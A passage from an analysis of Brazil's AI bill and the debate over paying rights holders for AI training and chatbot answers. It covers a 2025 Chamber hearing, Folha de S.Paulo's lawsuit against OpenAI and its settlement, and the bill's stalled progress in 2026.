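In the Chamber, Silva was one of six deputies whose requests led to a hearing on 10 September 2025 about generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information. In the transcript (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), João Brant, who spoke for the government, greets Silva as the hearing's promoter, and Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders thanks him for the request and for including her organisation. Silva does not speak in the 27-page transcript.

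His request shows that he wanted deputies to discuss the subject, and Barbosa's thanks suggest that he wanted them to hear from the press. Neither shows whether he supports Article 65, prefers an opt-out or would leave copyright to another law. His draft of Bill 2630 made platforms pay for the journalism they used, but he could support that and still oppose payment for AI training, because showing an article to readers and training a model on it raise different legal and practical problems. His silence at one hearing does not prove that he has no opinion, and he has had little occasion to show one by voting, since deputies were still waiting for a text of the AI bill in August 2026.

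### Would charging for training move it abroad?

Branco made the main economic case against the Senate's text at the hearing. Under the Berne Convention, the extent of an author's protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. A Brazilian writer whose books a company copies in another country must therefore sue there, under that country's rules. Some countries allow training without payment, and Branco argued that if Brazil charges too much, developers will train elsewhere, Brazilian authors will still receive nothing, and Brazil will lose the chance to develop competitive models of its own.

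He therefore proposed that text and data mining be free by default. Developers would pay only where a rights holder had opted out or where the work needed a licence, for example because it was behind a paywall. He also wanted the law to treat an answer that substantially reproduces a protected work as an infringement, even if the training was lawful.

Brant replied that training could move abroad under any model, including an opt-out. Branco told him he was entirely right, but still wanted flexibility for training. Brant was right that a developer unwilling to honour thousands of refusals can leave Brazil, just as one unwilling to pay can. But an opt-out would probably cost developers less than compulsory payment, and so give them less reason to leave. Brant's better argument was that rights holders in the European Union report that the opt-out there has not worked, because they are so much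 weaker than the companies they are trying to refuse.

According to slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, a company may train AI wherever it likes but must respect Brazilian law to offer its services in Brazil. This different approach to foreign training could work if Congress made payment a condition of access to the Brazilian market, since Brazil would then not need to apply its copyright law to copying done in Virginia or Singapore. Brazil would still need a way to find out what a foreign company had copied.

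Participants also disagreed about who would bear the cost. According to the presentation that warned about sensitive data, startups would have to pay as well as large companies, and society would end up with more limited AI. Carla Egydio spoke for Ajor, which represents 155 digital news outlets. She said that the companies using their work today are mostly large foreign ones that can afford to pay. She suggested a public licensing policy that would give small Brazilian developers a varied library of local and regional content. This would meet much of the objection about startups, though somebody would have to fund the licences.

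### Paying the person who made the work

Under Article 65, payment goes to rights holders, who are often not the works' authors, as with Article 31 of Silva's draft. Branco warned that this payment would not solve the social problem of creators losing work to AI.

Victor Drummond, who heads the actors' association Interartis, disagreed that payment would leave the social problem unsolved. He said Brazilian actors receive nothing when companies reuse their performances. During the pandemic, 1,200 of the association's 3,000 members asked it for R$600 to buy food, and it had enough in reserve to help just over a hundred. Under the system he wanted, AI companies would pay associations such as his, which would pass the money on to performers. The payment would compensate artists as a group for lost work, so nobody would have to calculate how much each performance had contributed to a given result.

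Branco answered that he agreed with Drummond and only wanted the payment to centre on authors and actors, ahead of publishers and labels. Drummond's example works because associations of performers would handle the money. A novelist who has transferred her rights to a publisher would need similar protection, and a duty to pay "rights holders" does not by itself provide it.

News outlets worried about their bargaining power. Egydio said that without collective bargaining, only large producers could negotiate, and she credited Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, with working to secure it. Brant added that the weaker side would need real power in arbitration. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur in the Chamber, feared that developers would license famous works and ignore small producers. Collective bargaining would not help small outlets if developers did not want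 their articles.

Antônio Paulo Santos of Fenaj, the journalists' federation, asked for compulsory payment to journalists themselves. He said Brazilian journalism lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT, so the figures are better evidence of how fragile the profession already was than of what AI has done to it. Santos also suggested taxing large technology companies through a Cide, a federal levy for a specific purpose. With a levy, nobody would have to prove which company had used which article, but the state would have to decide who received the money.

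### One article, used for training and then for an answer

Cortiz raised a problem that affects all these proposals. An AI company can use an article to train a model, and use it again when the finished system answers a question. He thought the Senate had written its rules for training and largely missed the later use.

In March, for example, a developer might copy the Pará news site's hospital investigation, along with millions of other pages, and train a model on them. The developer knows what it collected, so it can include the investigation in the summary that Article 62 requires. The site can forbid further use, and the developer owes it money under Article 65. That money has to be for the training as a whole because, once the model has learned from the text, Cortiz said, it is very hard to work out what share of an answer comes from any one document.

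In June a reader asks an AI service what went wrong at the hospital. The service searches the web, opens the investigation and summarises it in four sentences, and the reader never visits the site. A summary published in advance could not list this use, because the pages the service opens depend on what people ask. A second company might have trained its model only on licensed material that did not include the investigation. It would owe the site nothing for training, but its service could still open the investigation in June and give the reader the same four sentences.

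Cortiz's reading of Article 65 is the more natural one. The site's lawyer might argue that the article mentions "mining" as well as training, and that fetching a page to extract its contents is mining. But the article seems to mean mining done to build AI systems, which doesn't include answering a reader's question. Deputies could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

The June use is easier to trace than the March use because the service can identify which pages it opened. Cortiz gave the example of ProRata, a chatbot that shows what percentage of an answer came from each source. If a service set aside ten centavos per answer for its sources and attributed 60% of an answer to the investigation, the site would earn six centavos. But facts have no copyright, as Branco noted, so another site could still cheat by rewriting the investigation, appearing higher in the search results and collecting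 the six centavos.

The use of journalism in AI results may matter more to newspapers than its use in training. Egydio said that around 40% of people who see a summary in search results click on none of the links, and Cortiz put the loss of traffic to news portals at 60% to 70%. Neither named a study, and the figures measure different things, but both speakers were describing readers who get the news without visiting the outlet that paid for it. At the end of the hearing, Egydio said other countries are considering a solution with separate sources of funding for training and for results, especially those in search engines.

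### Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI

*Folha de S.Paulo*, one of Brazil's main newspapers, had sued OpenAI over both kinds of use three weeks before the hearing. Alvarenga, Schirru and colleagues (2025) describe the case in Wolters Kluwer's *The first major Generative AI and copyright case in Brazil*. Folha accused OpenAI of copying its site without permission, getting around its paywall and ignoring its instructions to web crawlers. It also said ChatGPT could reproduce passages word for word and that ChatGPT's summaries drew readers away, which it called unfair competition. It asked for damages, an end to the practice and the destruction of the models involved.

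The unfair competition claim helps a newspaper because it does not depend on copyright in the facts. OpenAI answered that its model keeps no copies, that training uses works only as data, and that news consists largely of facts, which nobody owns.

Branco and Drummond had argued over the same defence at the hearing. Drummond pointed to the end of Article 29 of the 1998 copyright law, which requires the author's permission for uses not yet invented. Branco replied that this does not settle whether a developer uses the work at all or only data extracted from it. Alvarenga and his co-authors think Folha had the stronger position under Brazilian law. Article 29 also requires the author's permission to include a work in a database, and Brazil has no general "fair use" defence like the one American developers rely on. Brazilian courts can recognise exceptions that the law does not list, but Alvarenga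 and his co-authors doubt that one would cover commercial training that competes with the original works. They are less sure that a Brazilian ruling could be enforced against training in an unknown location.

No court decided these questions. According to Brant, Folha had been seeking a deal when OpenAI stopped answering its emails but kept collecting the paper's pages 45,000 times a month. On 25 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Folha and the portal UOL, its first with Brazilian media. ChatGPT would show summaries of their reporting with links to the originals. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*, the agreement ended the lawsuit, and the companies did not disclose the price.

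Under the public terms, the two outlets mainly supply news in real time for ChatGPT's answers, a use that Cortiz thought the Senate had missed. Christofoletti (2026), in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*, writes that the content will also be used to train models. OpenAI's announcement does not mention training, so it is unclear whether Folha was paid for the copying it had complained about.

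Folha got its agreement after suing, which a small outlet could rarely afford to do. A presentation published by the Senado Federal warns that only the large media may be able to protect their copyright while the AI bill is stalled. It also reports that news outlets were unable to exercise an opt-out, which weakens the case for relying on one.

Other rights holders have since gone to court. The writer Fernando Morais sued OpenAI in São Paulo in August 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was trained on his books and reproduces them, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Author Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Use of Copyrighted Works* (2026). In November, the publisher L&PM asked a court in Rio Grande do Sul to notify OpenAI that it must explain the possible use of a pocket dictionary in training, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Editora L&PM vai à Justiça contra OpenAI por suposta violação de direitos* (2026).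 A sufficiently detailed summary under Article 62 would have let L&PM check whether the dictionary was used, without going to court.

In the *New York Times*'s American lawsuit against OpenAI, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered a possible compromise. It told the court in October that training should count as fair use but that chatbots should need permission to reproduce protected material in their answers. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a middle position. Under the same rule in Brazil, the site would not be paid when its hospital investigation was used for training in March. It could charge for passages copied into chatbot answers in June, but perhaps not for a summary of the facts in new words.

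### A bill without a final text

The Chamber sent Bill 2338 to a special committee on 29 April 2025, with Ribeiro as rapporteur. At the September hearing, he did not commit to a position on the copyright section. He wanted the law to recognise authors even after they had sold their rights, and he asked how anyone would charge for training when developers had already captured so much of the material. He found journalism harder still and admitted that he did not know what to do about search engines. Pedro Uczai, who was chairing by then, asked the organisations to submit proposed wording.

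Nine months later he still had no finished text. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, postponed the vote on 9 June 2026, saying that deputies were still drafting and needed to talk to the Senate first. Motta had reason to want an agreement, because any changes the Chamber makes will go back to the Senate, as with Bill 2630, and senators could restore what deputies had removed.

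By July the copyright section itself was in doubt. *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), from the lawyers' institute IAB, discussed the possibility that deputies would delete it. Egydio had already asked the committee in September to keep the section, arguing that without rules from Congress the courts would have to decide case by case.

Deleting the section would not make training free, because the 1998 copyright law would still apply. Drummond argued that the Senate's text suits AI companies better than current law, under which rights holders could bring millions of lawsuits if their lawyers used it fully. A company might still prefer deletion, since it could expect most authors never to sue and could settle with the few who do, as OpenAI did with Folha. By contrast, Article 65 would make it pay everyone whose work it used.

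On 3 August 2026 Congress's media council, the Conselho de Comunicação Social, held its own hearing on the bill. One subject was payment to journalists and others whose material AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without holding back innovation. Most people at the 2025 hearing already shared that goal, which leaves open the choice between payment and an opt-out.

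According to the transcript of the August meeting (Senado Federal, 2026), the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report. No report or vote appears to have followed by early December. Silva's term ends in January, so he will probably have no vote on the copyright section unless the Chamber acts before then.
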